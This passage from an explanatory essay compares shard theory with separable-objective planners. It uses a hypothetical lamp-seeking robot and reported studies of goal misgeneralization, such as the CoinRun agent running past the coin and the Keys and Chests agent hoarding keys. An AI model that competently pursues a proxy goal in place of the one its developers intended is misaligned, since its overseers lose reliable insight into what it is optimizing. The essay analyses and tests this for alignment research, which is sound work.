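Turner replied that shard theory is about how intelligence builds up from interlocking heuristics rather than a loose collection of shallow ones. He has also acknowledged a substantial gap between the theory's simple early shards and the sophisticated later ones that negotiate with each other.

Filling the gap would change the predictions. Suppose a policy contains several subagents, each active in different contexts, that all use the same general search. The policy's apparent goal would still change with cues, and editing one subagent would still leave the others alone. But each subagent could find new routes, take steps that training never rewarded, and keep its skills if its goal changed. Context-dependent behavior is therefore evidence against a single fixed objective, but it doesn't show that the system lacks a planner.

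The mixture may also change as systems improve. One respondent to *What should we think about shard theory in light of chain-of-thought agents?*, a March 2026 forum question, thinks the theory describes current language models' decisions fairly well but expects it to fail once smarter systems become more coherent.

### What would count against entangled heuristics

A good test would use an agent whose training rewarded different things in different surroundings. The experimenter would then rearrange the surroundings without changing what any action leads to. If the agent pursued the same thing in every arrangement, that would be evidence against the entangled account. The evidence would be stronger if the agent also took long, unfamiliar routes to that thing, including steps that training had never rewarded. Habits that happened to combine well could produce a few such routes, but it would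 be hard for them to explain success across many different obstacles.

Retargeting the agent in every context with no loss of skill would be at least as damaging to shard theory. It would be less damaging if the training history failed to predict which cues mattered. The agent might still run on heuristics, but shard theory would lose its main way of predicting them.

Evidence from inside the network could count against shard theory without counting against the broader entangled account. Shard theory adds up tendencies that it assumes are fairly independent. Researchers might instead find one tightly connected circuit in which every reward had slightly changed every part. They could not then pick out individual shards, but goal and skill would be more mixed than Turner and Pope suppose.

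Evidence that a system seeks power would not settle which account is correct. The separable account predicts that capable planners will seek power, but Carlsmith considers power-seeking quite compatible with messy goal-directedness too, and cites humans as an example.

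## Both predictions worked out on one example

The developers of an imaginary robot train it in a building where a lamp always stands at the north end, and they reward it for reaching that end. During training, going to the north end always means going to the lamp, so the same policies are optimal for both goals. Friedl and colleagues call such a training environment ambiguous.

After training, the developers move the lamp. The robot now starts each run at a junction, with the lamp d steps away along one corridor and the north end n steps away along another. The run ends when the robot reaches either place. The developers vary the distances and count how often the robot goes to the lamp.

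### Three robots at the junction

Suppose the robot is a planner whose only goal is the north end. It goes to the lamp by mistake in 2% of runs. Since the lamp is worth nothing to it, this rate is the same whether the lamp is near or far.

Now suppose the robot runs on habits. One tendency draws it toward any lamp it can see, and another sends it north. Right next to the lamp, the lamp tendency would be 2 points stronger than the other, and it loses half a point with each step of distance. With only two options, the softmax becomes the logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), which turns a lead of x points into a probability. The robot therefore goes to the lamp with probability

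σ(2 − 0.5d)

This is 73% when the lamp is 2 steps away, 50% at 4 steps and 12% at 8. The developers might take these figures as proof of habits, because the robot's apparent goal changes with its distance from the lamp, which would not matter to a robot that only wanted to go north.

But a planner can produce the same figures. Suppose a third robot has one fixed function, which gives the lamp and the north end the same value V and deducts 0.5 for each step. The lamp then scores V − 0.5d and the north end V − 0.5n. A perfect planner would always go to the nearer place. A noisy planner chooses each option with a probability proportional to the exponential of its score, so it makes costly mistakes less often than cheap ones. V cancels out, and this robot goes to the lamp with probability

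σ(0.5(n − d))

When n is 4, this equals σ(2 − 0.5d), which is the habit robot's curve. The planner's function never changes. It assigns value to both places, and the planner tends to choose the one that takes less walking. Context-dependent behavior therefore rules out the planner whose function assigns value only to the north end, but not a separable objective.

The same difficulty arises with real systems. Arghal and colleagues also tested their language model on grids with two equally short paths to the goal, one of which had a useless key on it. The model picked up the key in 67% of runs, compared with 17% on grids where they had removed the door. A habit of approaching nearby keys could explain both figures. So could a fixed function that gave keys a small value and penalized extra steps, since collecting a key on a shortest path adds no steps. The two sets of grids also differed in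 other ways, so the comparison is rough.

### Changes that separate them

The developers can separate the two curves by moving the north end. If the north end is 8 steps away and the lamp is 4, the noisy planner saves 4 steps by choosing the lamp, and it does so 88% of the time. The habit robot still goes to the lamp 50% of the time, because neither of its tendencies depends on n.

A few runs at these distances would be enough to tell the two explanations apart. If they start out equally likely and the robot goes to the lamp in nine of ten runs, the odds favor the planner by about 39 to 1. If it goes to the lamp in five of ten, the odds favor habits by about 77 to 1. With the north end 4 steps away, even a thousand runs would not change the odds. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* found more generally that a small number of well-chosen environments can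 settle which of several rewards an optimal agent is pursuing.

In another test, the developers put the north end back at 4 steps and place the lamp behind a low wall that the robot can see over. The lamp is 2 steps away in a straight line, but reaching it now takes 10 steps. The planner's figure falls from 73% to 5%, while the figure for a habit triggered by the sight of a nearby lamp stays at 73%. Researchers have examined this difference in a real maze-solving network and found that straight-line distance mattered.

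The wall test works because it changes what an action leads to but not the cue. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) bases its definition of an agent on a similar idea, that an agent would behave differently if it knew that its actions had different effects. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe is not an agent, because it would stay the same size if the pipe were wider. By this definition, most networks trained by reinforcement learning are not agents, because once training stops they cannot adapt to a change in how their actions affect the world, although the training process could have produced a different network. A planner can still respond to a wall it sees, because the wall is part of its input. The test needs a change that the robot can see, because if the developers secretly swapped its left and right motors, a planner and a bundle of habits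 might fail in the same way.

*Simple Plans or Sophisticated Habits?* (Akam, Costa and Dayan, 2015) describes a related test that psychologists use on animals. An animal learns to press two levers for two flavors of food. The experimenter then pairs one flavor with illness, away from the levers, and watches which lever the animal presses when neither delivers anything. An animal that considers the outcome prefers the lever for the other flavor, while an animal acting from habit presses both equally. This test is hard to transfer to the robot. If the robot's fixed function assigns value to the lamp itself, the robot will still pursue the lamp after the developers stop rewarding it for going there, so it is easier to change the route than the lamp's value.

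The developers could also hide the lamp behind a screen after the robot has seen it. A planner that remembers where the lamp is should go there as often as before, whereas a robot acting on a habit triggered by sight should mostly stop going. If the developers also made an internal edit that made the lamp less attractive, the edit should change only the planner's behavior while the lamp is hidden.

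The table gives the share of runs in which each robot goes to the lamp.

| Situation | Planner that wants only the north end | Noisy planner that values both places | Habits triggered by sight |
|---|---|---|---|
| North end 4 steps away, lamp 2 | 2% | 73% | 73% |
| North end 4, lamp 4 | 2% | 50% | 50% |
| North end 4, lamp 8 | 2% | 12% | 12% |
| North end 8, lamp 4 | 2% | 88% | 50% |
| North end 4, lamp 2 in a straight line but 10 on foot | 2% | 5% | 73% |
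| North end 4, lamp 2 but hidden after the robot has seen it | 2% | 73% | Well below 73% |
| Internal edit that makes the lamp less attractive | No change | Falls whether or not the lamp is in view | Falls only when the lamp is in view |

### How each account can absorb a contrary result

These tests compare robots that have exact formulas. A real network doesn't come with a formula, and someone who favors one account can usually adjust that account to fit an unwelcome result.

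Suppose the robot goes to the lamp in half the runs when the north end is 8 steps away and the lamp is 4. This counts against the noisy planner, but its defender can propose a goal with several terms. Let the lamp be worth 2 points more than the north end, and let each step toward the lamp subtract 0.5 points while steps north subtract nothing. The planner's curve is then σ(2 − 0.5d) for every n, the same as the habit robot's. This goal is strange but fixed, so it can still be a separable objective.

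That planner would still avoid the walled-off lamp, since the wall makes the walk longer. If the robot heads for the lamp anyway, the defender can say that it falsely believes, for example, that it can walk through the wall. If so, the robot should change course once it has bumped into the wall and registered that it can't get through, whereas a robot driven by the sight of the lamp may keep pushing. Researchers can also try to read a system's beliefs from its internal activity, as Arghal and colleagues did with their decoded maps.

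The defender can also attribute the error to weak planning. A planner that doesn't search far ahead might use straight-line distance as a guide and set off toward a lamp it can't easily reach. Its goal would be separate from its skills, but the skills would be poor. In that case, a simpler wall or more time to plan should reduce the error.

Even the planner whose only goal is the north end can show some context-dependence if it makes mistakes less often when they lose more points. Suppose its objective assigns 3.9 points to the north end and none to the lamp, and subtracts 0.5 for each step. With the north end 4 steps away, the planner goes to the lamp in about 5% of runs when the lamp is 2 steps away, 2% at 4 steps and 0.3% at 8. The habit robot's figures are far larger, so the developers should look at the size of an effect as well as its direction.

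Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018) show in *Agents and Devices* how much such assumptions can matter. They traced paths through a small grid containing four colored balloons and calculated how probable each path was under two descriptions. The first treated the system as a "device" that chose each move based on what was in front of it and its last move. The second treated it as an "agent" that took the best route to one of the balloons, apart from some mistakes. A path that turned at every wall fitted the device description far better. A 66-step path to a balloon 36 steps away still fitted the agent description about 100,000 times better, because a simple reactive rule would have had trouble reaching the balloon.

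Another path headed for one balloon, then turned away and went to a different one. If the agent had to keep a single goal, the device description fitted this path about a trillion times better than the agent description. When Orseau and colleagues let the agent switch goals occasionally, the agent description fitted about 700 trillion times better than the device description. Each switch lowers the probability of the path somewhat, but here that reduction was small compared with the gain from allowing switches.

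A defender of habits has similar options. Suppose the robot goes to the lamp in 88% of runs when the north end is 8 steps away. The defender can add that the tendency to go north also weakens by half a point per step, which gives σ(0.5(n − d)), the planner's curve. If the robot avoids the walled-off lamp, the defender can propose another habit, turning away from things behind walls. In each case, the habits happen to generalize as a plan would.

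Akam and colleagues showed that this can happen in simulations of a task that psychologists use to detect planning. The subject chooses A or B. A usually leads to state *a* and B to state *b*, but sometimes the outcomes are reversed, and one state pays off more often than the other. If A happens to lead to *b* and *b* pays off, a planner will tend to choose B next, because B usually leads to *b*. An agent with a simple habit of repeating rewarded actions will tend to choose A again. Akam and colleagues simulated an agent that learned fixed responses such as "after a reward in *a*, choose A". It never looked ahead, but the usual analyses would have classed it as a planner. It also earned more reward than an agent with the simpler habit, so training could well favor such responses.

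Researchers have made the opposite mistake with people. In several experiments, participants learned to press keys for two snacks and then ate one of them until they were full. Many kept pressing the key for that snack, and some researchers took this for habit. In *The evaluation of devaluation*, Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026) suspected that these people still wanted the snack, perhaps to eat later. They repeated the experiment on 107 participants with money instead of snacks, and made one outcome lose money instead of earning it. Apparent habits became much rarer, and they were more common among participants who had misunderstood the instructions, so an apparent habit can be a plan based on a misunderstanding.

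Either account becomes weaker if it keeps adding assumptions. The habit account needs a new assumption for each new kind of obstacle, whereas the account of a planner that understands obstacles needs none. Someone who defends the planner account by saying that the lamp is worth more to the robot when it looks near has made the robot's values depend on the situation, as the entangled account proposed. Adjusting an account after a surprising result is fair, provided the adjusted version must then predict the robot's behavior in an untried situation.

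### What behavior alone cannot settle

The lamp tests work because they compare only a few explanations. If any combination of goal and planning method is allowed, no amount of behavior can single one out. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) treats a policy as the product of a reward function and a "planner", meaning any rule that turns a reward function into behavior. For every policy and every reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward function. The habit robot might have a planner that ignores its goal and always produces the same responses. It might also have the goal of avoiding both the lamp and the north end, and a planner that consistently fails to achieve it.

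Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring the simplest explanation doesn't help, because absurd combinations of planner and goal are among the simplest. Anyone who can describe a sensible planner and its goal can reverse both with a few more words and get the same behavior. Observing the system in more environments doesn't help either, since their argument already assumes that the observer knows the whole policy. The more hopeful result about well-chosen environments applies to agents that act optimally, and real networks don't act optimally. Armstrong and Mindermann, who were writing about human preferences, conclude that an observer has to assume something about which goals or mistakes are reasonable. Looking inside a network gives researchers evidence that the policy alone does not, but they still have to decide which part of the network counts as the goal.

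An observer who makes a wrong assumption about how an agent chooses its actions can infer the wrong goal. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study how far an agent can depart from an observer's model of it before the observer draws false conclusions. Suppose an observer mistakes the habit robot for a noisy planner that loses 0.5 points per step. With the lamp 4 steps away, the robot goes to it half the time at every n. The observer will conclude that the north end is worth the same as the lamp when n is 4, 2 points more when n is 8, and 4 points more when n is 12. This rise with distance is a sign that the observer's model is wrong, but it only shows up if the observer tests more than one distance.

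Even if the system is a planner, its past behavior may be weak evidence of what it will do next. Bellot and colleagues quantify this for their medical AI. They calculate a lower bound on how much better the AI expects one treatment to be than the other, on a scale from −1 to 1. An observer can rule out the worse treatment only if this bound is above zero. For one of the two comparisons, the bound is −0.4 even if the observer knows the AI's goal. If the AI instead pursues its own idea of health, which is at least 90% likely to count a patient as healthy when the official measure does, the bound drops to −0.64. If the observer knows nothing about how the two are related, the bound is −1, and past behavior provides no information.

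They also proved that if an AI learns only that some part of its environment has changed, not how, its past behavior cannot rule out any decision. A robot that knew only that something in the building had changed might reasonably turn either way at the junction.

The goal itself is also hard to specify. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* illustrates this with a mouse that seems to want cheese. The mouse might want that piece, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry, and it might not want the cheese if it could only eat it later. Similarly, the robot might be seeking any lamp, anything bright, or the warmest spot in the building. Tests with an unlit lamp or a sunny window would distinguish some of these possibilities, but the goal could always be specified more finely. If the developers removed the lamp, a robot that wanted only the lamp might wander about as if it had no goal.

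The same paper expresses doubt that looking inside will help much, because very different internal states can produce the same goal-directed behavior. It reports training up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, and then training classifiers to identify the task from a network's raw parameters. The classifiers did no better than chance. This is a reason not to expect every goal to have a recognizable signature. But raw parameters are a difficult place to look, and the result doesn't show that researchers would fail if they studied one network's activity while it worked.

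*Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) argues that even for a system as simple as a thermostat, whether it counts as an agent depends on the observer's frame of reference. Orseau and colleagues note that a thermostat can be described about equally well as turning on the heating when the room is cold or as trying to keep the room at a set temperature.

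## Game-playing agents that competently did the wrong thing

Researchers have run experiments on real networks similar to the imaginary one with the lamp robot. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) was the first paper to demonstrate goal misgeneralization in deep reinforcement learning. The researchers trained agents to play simple arcade games, then moved the objects in the games or changed how many there were, and watched what the agents pursued.

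The games come from Procgen, a suite that generates new levels automatically so that an agent can't succeed by memorizing a few of them. Agents typically trained for 200 million steps on 100,000 levels. They received only the current screen image and had no memory of earlier ones.

### Running past the coin

In CoinRun, the agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Reaching the coin earns 10 points, the only reward in the game, and ends the episode. During training, the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall. For the test, Langosco and colleagues put it in a random place that the agent could reach. The agent still got through the level competently, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end.

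The CoinRun agent's learned goal is described as "move right", which is hardly more than an instruction to keep pressing one button. A planner whose function U measured distance to the right would run past the coin, and so would an agent with habits of pressing right and jumping over whatever comes near. A level where the only way forward led left for a while could distinguish them, since the planner should turn back while the agent with habits should keep pressing right. But CoinRun levels run from left to right and offer few such detours.

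Another paper, *CoinRun* (2023), uses a baseline agent that chooses randomly among three moves, all rightward. It collects a coin only if it happens to run into it. The paper also shows a trained agent stuck at the end of a level, jumping against the right-hand wall while the coin lies in view behind the agent. A planner that valued only being far to the right would also have no reason to leave the wall, so this behavior doesn't show that the agent is mindless.

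When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin randomly in just 2% of the training levels, the agents became much better at pursuing it, and more randomization helped further. Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment with a different network and training algorithm. Their agent trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level, and it then found coins anywhere in the level. If the agent had learned to approach coins only in surroundings like those where it had earned reward, it should have done worse near the start of a level. This is slight evidence that the agent learned a goal that applies everywhere, although the network may represent the start of a level much as it represents the last fifth.

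*The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) uses the two kinds of agent to illustrate a formal test of intention. Roughly, an agent intends an outcome if it would change its policy once it could get that outcome another way. With the coin directly in front of it, the agent from the original training still headed for the end of the level, so getting the coin was not a sufficient reason for its policy. The agent trained with varied coin positions changed its policy, so by this test it intended to get the coin. The test identifies what an agent's behavior depends on, but an agent could pass it with either a separable objective or a habit of approaching coins.

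"Move right" may not completely describe even the original agents. Langosco and colleagues calculated how often an agent would miss the coin if it couldn't see it. Their agents missed it less often than that, even when every coin in training had been at the end of the level, so the coin seems to have attracted them a little. Shah and colleagues found no such attraction, since their original agent scored almost the same whether or not the coin was visible. Their network had a memory and Langosco and colleagues' network did not, so each team may be right about its own agents.

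If the attraction to coins is real, it could come from a planner that gives coins a small fixed value or from a bundle of habits that includes a weak tendency to approach them. The planner would collect a coin whenever the detour was short enough. For an agent acting on habits, whether it collected a coin would depend on how the coin looked on the screen, even if reaching it took a long detour. An average miss rate combines all these cases, so it can't distinguish the planner from the habits.

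### A wall the agent could walk through

The agent might also have been heading for the wall at the end of the level. To test this, Langosco and colleagues made the wall passable. The agents reached it 114 times and every time passed through it and kept moving right, so they were following a direction rather than heading for the wall.

The training algorithm trains two parts of the same network: an "actor", which chooses the actions, and a "critic", which estimates how much reward the agent can expect from its current situation. When an action turns out better than the critic estimated, the algorithm makes the actor more likely to repeat it. The critic had learned something different from the actor. Langosco and colleagues collected its estimates for 950 images from different stages of levels, some with a coin and some without. The estimates were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere,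 and the coin made no discernible difference. In the runs with the passable wall, the estimate was highest when the agent was just in front of the wall, and the actor then took the agent through it.

This mismatch rules out one simple kind of separable objective, in which the critic's estimate is the goal and the actor pursues it. Such an actor would have stayed at the wall or come back to it. The mismatch might also seem to favor entangled heuristics, because the actor and critic share the layers that process the image but respond to different proxies, so the network has no single goal that both use.

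But the critic doesn't choose actions. It only helps train the actor, and an experimenter could delete it after training without changing the agent's behavior. Its estimates are forecasts, not preferences. During training, an agent at the wall was about to receive 10 points, so a high estimate there was correct, and the critic was never trained on what lay beyond the wall. An actor with one fixed goal could be paired with a critic that makes bad forecasts in unfamiliar places. The two proxies would be evidence of entanglement only if they competed for control of the agent's movements, and here only one of them had any control.

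The mismatch between the actor and critic matters more for how goals form, because the actor learned from the critic's estimates and still ended up with a different proxy. Langosco and colleagues conclude that an agent could pursue the wrong goal even if its critic had learned to value the right things. Inspecting the critic is therefore not a reliable way to predict what the actor will do.

### Hoarding keys

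In CoinRun, the proxy and the reward always occurred together in training. In the game Keys and Chests, the proxy was a means to the reward. The agent moves through a maze, picking up any key it reaches. Opening a chest uses up one key, and only opening chests earns reward. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so every key was useful, but the test mazes had twice as many keys as chests, so half the keys were useless.

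In the test mazes, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before it opened the last chest. This gained it nothing, and the delay reduced its return because the training discounts later rewards. The game shows the agent's keys as small icons in the top right corner of the screen, and the agent occasionally spent the rest of the episode trying to collect these icons, leaving chests unopened.

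A fixed goal explains the hoarding well. If U gives keys a value of their own, a planner will collect them in any maze and keep collecting after it has enough for all the chests. Keys might have acquired this value during training because they were scarce and the agent came across them more often than it earned reward. A habit of approaching any key in view would also explain the hoarding. Some early key collection would be sensible even for an agent that only wanted chests. Abdel Sadek and colleagues, who built their own version of the game, point out that a short detour for several keys can speed up the opening of later chests. Their test levels had three chests, so they looked for agents that carried more than three keys.

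The agent's movement toward the icons is harder to explain with a fixed goal. If its goal was to possess keys, it already had the ones the icons represented, and if its goal was to open chests, it could have used them. A tendency to move toward anything that looks like a key would lead to this mistake. The change in the mazes probably made it worse. Chests were plentiful in training, so the agent could spend its keys quickly and would rarely have seen a long row of icons. In the test mazes, the row kept growing as the agent accumulated keys.

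Someone who believes the agent had a separable objective can reply that it mistook the icons for keys in the maze. The agent's persistence doesn't refute this, because the network had no memory and so couldn't notice over time that the icons were out of reach. An experimenter could move the icons to another part of the screen. A planner that confused them with keys should look for a route to them, whereas an agent acting from habit might move toward that side of the screen even if that led into a dead end. Replacing the icons with a number wouldn't distinguish the two explanations, since both predict that this would end the distraction.

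Shah and colleagues found similar hoarding in a game they call Monster Gridworld. The agent gains a point for each apple it eats and loses a point whenever a monster catches it. Shields earn nothing, but a monster that runs into a shielded agent is destroyed along with the shield. The best policy is to collect shields while there are monsters and apples afterward. Agents trained on 25-step episodes almost always had monsters around. In 200-step episodes, they often destroyed all the monsters and then kept collecting shields at the expense of apples. Agents trained on 100-step episodes had experienced the period after the monsters were gone, and they switched to apples.

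The agents trained on short episodes didn't ignore apples, though. Shah and colleagues place the agents' behavior in the middle of a spectrum between pursuing the intended goal and always preferring shields. A planner that gave shields a modest fixed value could behave this way, and so could an agent whose tendency to collect shields weakened but didn't disappear when no monster was in sight. The training episodes almost never showed what the agent would do without monsters, so the reward did little to shape that behavior.

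### Testing whether a path looks goal-directed

Langosco and colleagues wanted a formal way to distinguish an agent that pursues the wrong goal from one that has simply broken down. They adapted the comparison between "agents" and "devices" that Orseau and colleagues had applied to paths among colored balloons. Let τ be the path that a system takes. For each reward function R, let p(τ | R) be the probability that an agent pursuing R would take that path, and let η(R) be the prior probability of R, meaning its probability before anyone saw the path. The probability of the path under the agent description is

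p_agent(τ) = Σ η(R) · p(τ | R)

where the sum runs over all the reward functions under consideration. The device description sums in the same way over fixed rules d for reacting to what is in front of the system:

p_device(τ) = Σ η(d) · p(τ | d)

"Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning" defines a policy as misgeneralizing its goal if it earns little reward in the new setting and p_agent is larger than p_device on average.

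The test used a 20-by-20 grid, and each possible goal was to reach one of the accessible squares. The table gives the negative logarithm of each probability, so a lower number means a better fit, and a difference of 1 means the probabilities differ by a factor of about 2.7.

| Path | Fit as an agent | Fit as a device | Probability that it is an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal in its usual place, system reaches it | 5.7 | 20.8 | 0.9999 |
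| Goal moved, system goes to the old place | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999 |
| Start moved, system wanders | 72 | 69 | 0.0674 |
| Goal and start moved, system reaches the goal | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |

The system that went to the old place fitted the agent description about 8 million times better than the device description. The wandering system fitted the device description slightly better. The test therefore sorted the paths as intended, but the team had constructed them by rule instead of taking them from trained networks. The path to the old place was the shortest route there, so it is unsurprising that it looked like the work of an agent trying to reach that square. Langosco and colleagues acknowledge that in larger environments it is hard to choose a useful set of possible goals, and the calculation soon becomes unmanageable.

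Even if a system were clearly classified as an agent, that would not show that it plans. Orseau and colleagues give the example of the policy network in AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program. This network can play Go at a high level without search, by reacting to the board position. A description of it as a device would be a huge list of apparently arbitrary numbers, while "it wants to win at Go" is short and predicts its moves well. The comparison measures which description is simpler for an observer to use, and a goal can be the simplest description of a large set of well-coordinated habits. Langosco and colleagues also say that their experiments don't demonstrate that any network learned to search.

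The test also has no category for a system with several goals that different contexts trigger. Suppose an agent runs to one corner when the walls are blue and to another when they are red. The formula applies to each path separately and can use a different R for each. Every path would therefore count as the work of an agent, and the result would not show that the goal depended on wall color.

The same system may count as a device if its goal changes partway along a path. This happened in the balloon example until Orseau and colleagues allowed the agent to switch goals. Langosco and colleagues did not include goal switching. Including it would help only partly, because it gives a switch at step t a probability of 1/(t + 1) whatever the agent can see, and so treats an agent that changes its mind at random the same as one that goes after keys whenever a key comes into view.

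An experimenter could extend the test by comparing descriptions across many paths. Suppose there are ten runs with blue walls and ten with red, and up to 400 squares could be the goal. A description with a separate goal for each run needs twenty goals, each of which divides its prior probability by up to 400. A description in which wall color sets the goal needs only two. If the agent's destination did follow the color, the second description would be far more probable than the first. It would also be more probable than a description with a single goal, which would have to treat half of the runs as mistakes. But the experimenter would have to think of wall color as a possible trigger.

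### What a list of failures cannot show

The many examples of agents that competently pursue the wrong thing do not show that trained networks usually fail in this way, or that they therefore usually contain something like a separable objective. This is because the definition of goal misgeneralization excludes systems that break down or act randomly. Shah and colleagues included a model among their examples only if it kept clear capabilities in the new setting and scored nearly as well as possible on some non-trivial task.

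A list of goal misgeneralization cases shows that coherent failures, in which a system competently pursues some other goal, happen after a distribution shift, but not how common they are. Because researchers compiling such a list collect only coherent failures, every case on it would be coherent whether these made up 90% or 10% of all failures after a shift. The list would just take longer to compile at 10%.

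The agents in these studies also failed incoherently when researchers changed something else, as the sphere agent did when its view was upside down. In their conference slides, Langosco and colleagues illustrate capability failure by changing the contrast of the images that the CoinRun agent sees. Nobody counts these cases as goal misgeneralization, but a study of how networks usually fail would have to include them.

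Shah and colleagues say they deliberately designed many of their examples to produce goal misgeneralization, so these examples provide little information about how likely it is in practice. Langosco and colleagues likewise chose games with an obvious proxy. The failures in those games were reliable, since the same behavior appeared when they repeated the training from different random starting points. This makes it unlikely that they selected a few unusual runs, but it doesn't show that the games are typical.

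Summaries can also make behavior look more coherent than it was. Langosco and colleagues describe the agent in Keys and Chests as collecting as many keys as possible and sometimes visiting chests. This fairly summarizes most of what it did, but it leaves out the icons, which are the most informative evidence for choosing between the two accounts.

None of this is evidence that incoherent failures are the typical ones. To find out which failures are typical, researchers would have to choose the shifts without regard to the results and count every kind of failure. Shah and colleagues suggest testing agents on changes to features that never varied in training, and estimating what fraction of those features lead to goal misgeneralization. Some later work comes closer to this. For example, *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) tested over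 100 agents without first selecting those that failed coherently.

### When the proxy wins

Langosco and colleagues expected networks to be more likely to learn a proxy if it is simpler to detect than the intended goal, or if the agent encounters it more often. Abdel Sadek and colleagues have since measured how rare the situations that distinguish the two goals must be for the agent to learn the proxy instead. They built three maze games for a simulated mouse and varied the share of distinguishing levels in training from one in 100,000 to one in ten. In one game the cheese is usually in the top left corner, and in another it is usually on a dish. The third is their version of Keys and Chests, with 3 keys and 10 chests in the usual levels and 10 keys and 3 chests in the distinguishing ones.

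With ordinary training, agents kept pursuing the corner or the keys until about 10% of the levels were distinguishing. About 1% was enough to correct agents that pursued the dish. The 2% that corrected the CoinRun agents is therefore not a general threshold. Abdel Sadek and colleagues also checked that the low scores came from the wrong goal rather than a loss of skill. The agents still did well on the usual levels, and they scored highly on the distinguishing levels when the researchers counted visits to the corner or the dish instead of the cheese.

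The proxy's visibility in the input strongly affected how easily the network learned the wrong goal. The network receives each level as a stack of grids, each marking the positions of one kind of object. In the main experiments, six grids marked the dish and only one marked the cheese. When the researchers used one grid for each, even ordinary training was fairly resistant to learning the wrong goal. Adding more copies of the dish grid made it much more vulnerable, although the copies contained no new information and the reward stayed the same. A network may therefore learn a proxy partly because its input makes the proxy prominent. This is consistent with both accounts, since prominence could affect which goal a planner acquires or which habits grow strongest.

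In the game with the dish, agents trained with one distinguishing level in a thousand gradually stopped going to the dish when training continued beyond the usual 200 million steps. When such levels were rarer, even 1.5 billion steps did not fix the problem.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues propose a different training objective, based on regret. The regret of a policy π in a level θ is the gap between the best possible score and the score that π gets:

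G(π; θ) = max V(π′; θ) − V(π; θ)

where V is the expected score and the maximum runs over all policies π′. Ordinary training looks for a high average score. Minimax regret training looks for the policy whose regret is smallest in the level where it is largest. A mouse that always goes to the corner loses little on average if the cheese is rarely anywhere else. But if scores run from 0 to 1, its regret in one of those rare levels can be as high as 1, however rare they are.

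They proved that if a policy's worst regret is within ε of the minimum, its average score will be within ε of the best possible on any mixture of the levels. The proof assumes that the agent can see the whole level, so some policy does as well as possible in every level and the minimum worst regret is zero. The guarantee covers only the levels available for training and requires a correct reward in all of them.

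In practice, a program has to find the levels with high regret. One method stores levels where the agent seems to be doing worse than it could and trains on them repeatedly. A more advanced method also trains on slightly edited copies of these levels. With the cheese in the corner, both methods produced agents that went for the cheese when only 1% of levels were distinguishing. When the researchers computed the best possible score for each level exactly, the editing method worked even when only one level in 100,000 was distinguishing.

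Usually the best possible score is unknown, so the program has to estimate it from the agent's best score so far in that level. In Keys and Chests, this estimate made the editing method do worse than ordinary training. An agent rarely gets a high score by luck in a maze with few chests, so the estimate was too low there and the program calculated little regret for the levels that mattered most.

Agents trained between the two extremes give the most direct evidence of what a network has learned. For each training setup in the game with the corner, Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested one trained agent in 122 levels that differed only in the position of the cheese. Agents succeeded at more cheese positions when distinguishing levels were more common in training or the training method was more advanced. Some agents had "blind spots", positions where they did badly even though they coped with others.

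If training had replaced one fixed goal with another, an agent that had learned to want cheese should go for it wherever it could find a way there. Entangled heuristics would more likely produce a tendency to approach the cheese that works only in some places, which is closer to the observed results. But the maps show the average score for each position, and a low score could also mean that the agent wanted the cheese and got lost. A planner that valued both the cheese and the corner might also choose differently depending on the distance to each, as the lamp robot did. Recording where the mouse went when it scored low would help distinguish these explanations.

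## One maze-solving network, predicted in advance and then examined inside

Researchers have recorded where one such network moved a simulated mouse in a maze and studied the network's internal activity. Langosco and colleagues trained the network on the game that Abdel Sadek and colleagues later rebuilt as their corner game. The mouse starts at the bottom left of the maze and earns 10 points for reaching a piece of cheese, which ends the episode. The cheese was always in the 5-by-5 block of squares at the top right during training, but it could be anywhere in the maze during testing.

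The mazes have up to 25 by 25 squares and no loops, so only one direct route connects any two squares. The network has 3.5 million parameters and takes the whole maze as input at every step. By the end of training, the mouse reached the cheese in nearly every episode.

### What readers expected

In 2023, before his team published any results, Turner asked readers to post forecasts and promised to share the findings however they turned out. One question offered three descriptions of the network: it plans toward a single objective, it has several goals that different contexts activate, or it is something stranger than either. Three readers each put 10% on a single objective. They put 40%, 60% and 20% on several goals, and the rest on something stranger. A fourth reader put 0.5% on a single objective and 99% on something stranger.

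The respondents were a few volunteers replying to a leading shard theorist, and one had already talked with the team about its results. The question had no scoring rule, and both "several contextual goals" and "something stranger" could describe entangled heuristics. The replies therefore show that these readers did not expect a clean planner, but not who was right.

Other forecasts were easier to check. One reader expected the mouse to head right by default and turn aside only for cheese within about five squares, measured in a straight line. Another expected it to take the shortest path to the cheese in very small mazes, but to go to the top right first in very large ones and then look for the cheese. Turner had used shard theory to predict that straight-line distance to the cheese would affect the mouse's behavior even after controlling for walking distance.

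Readers also estimated the probability that someone could change what the agent was trying to do without affecting its general ability to solve mazes. This is close to asking whether its objective is separable. Four answers were 12%, 30%, 30% and 60%.

### When the mouse went for the cheese

Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, studied about 5,000 mazes in which the mouse had to choose at a fork between the route to the cheese and the route to the top-right corner. The cheese was outside the region where it appeared during training. The mouse reached the cheese in 71.4% of these mazes. In many of the others it went to the top right, but in some it settled in neither place.

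Three features helped to predict the outcome:

- the straight-line distance from the cheese to the top-right corner
- the walking distance from the fork to the cheese
- the straight-line distance from the fork to the cheese

The team used logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of the features into a probability. It predicted the outcome correctly in 82.4% of mazes not used to fit the weights. Always guessing "cheese" would have been right in 71.4%, so the regression made almost two-fifths fewer errors. All three weights were negative, so the mouse was less likely to get the cheese when any of these distances was longer. The effect was fairly smooth, without the sharp cutoff at five squares that one reader had thought possible.

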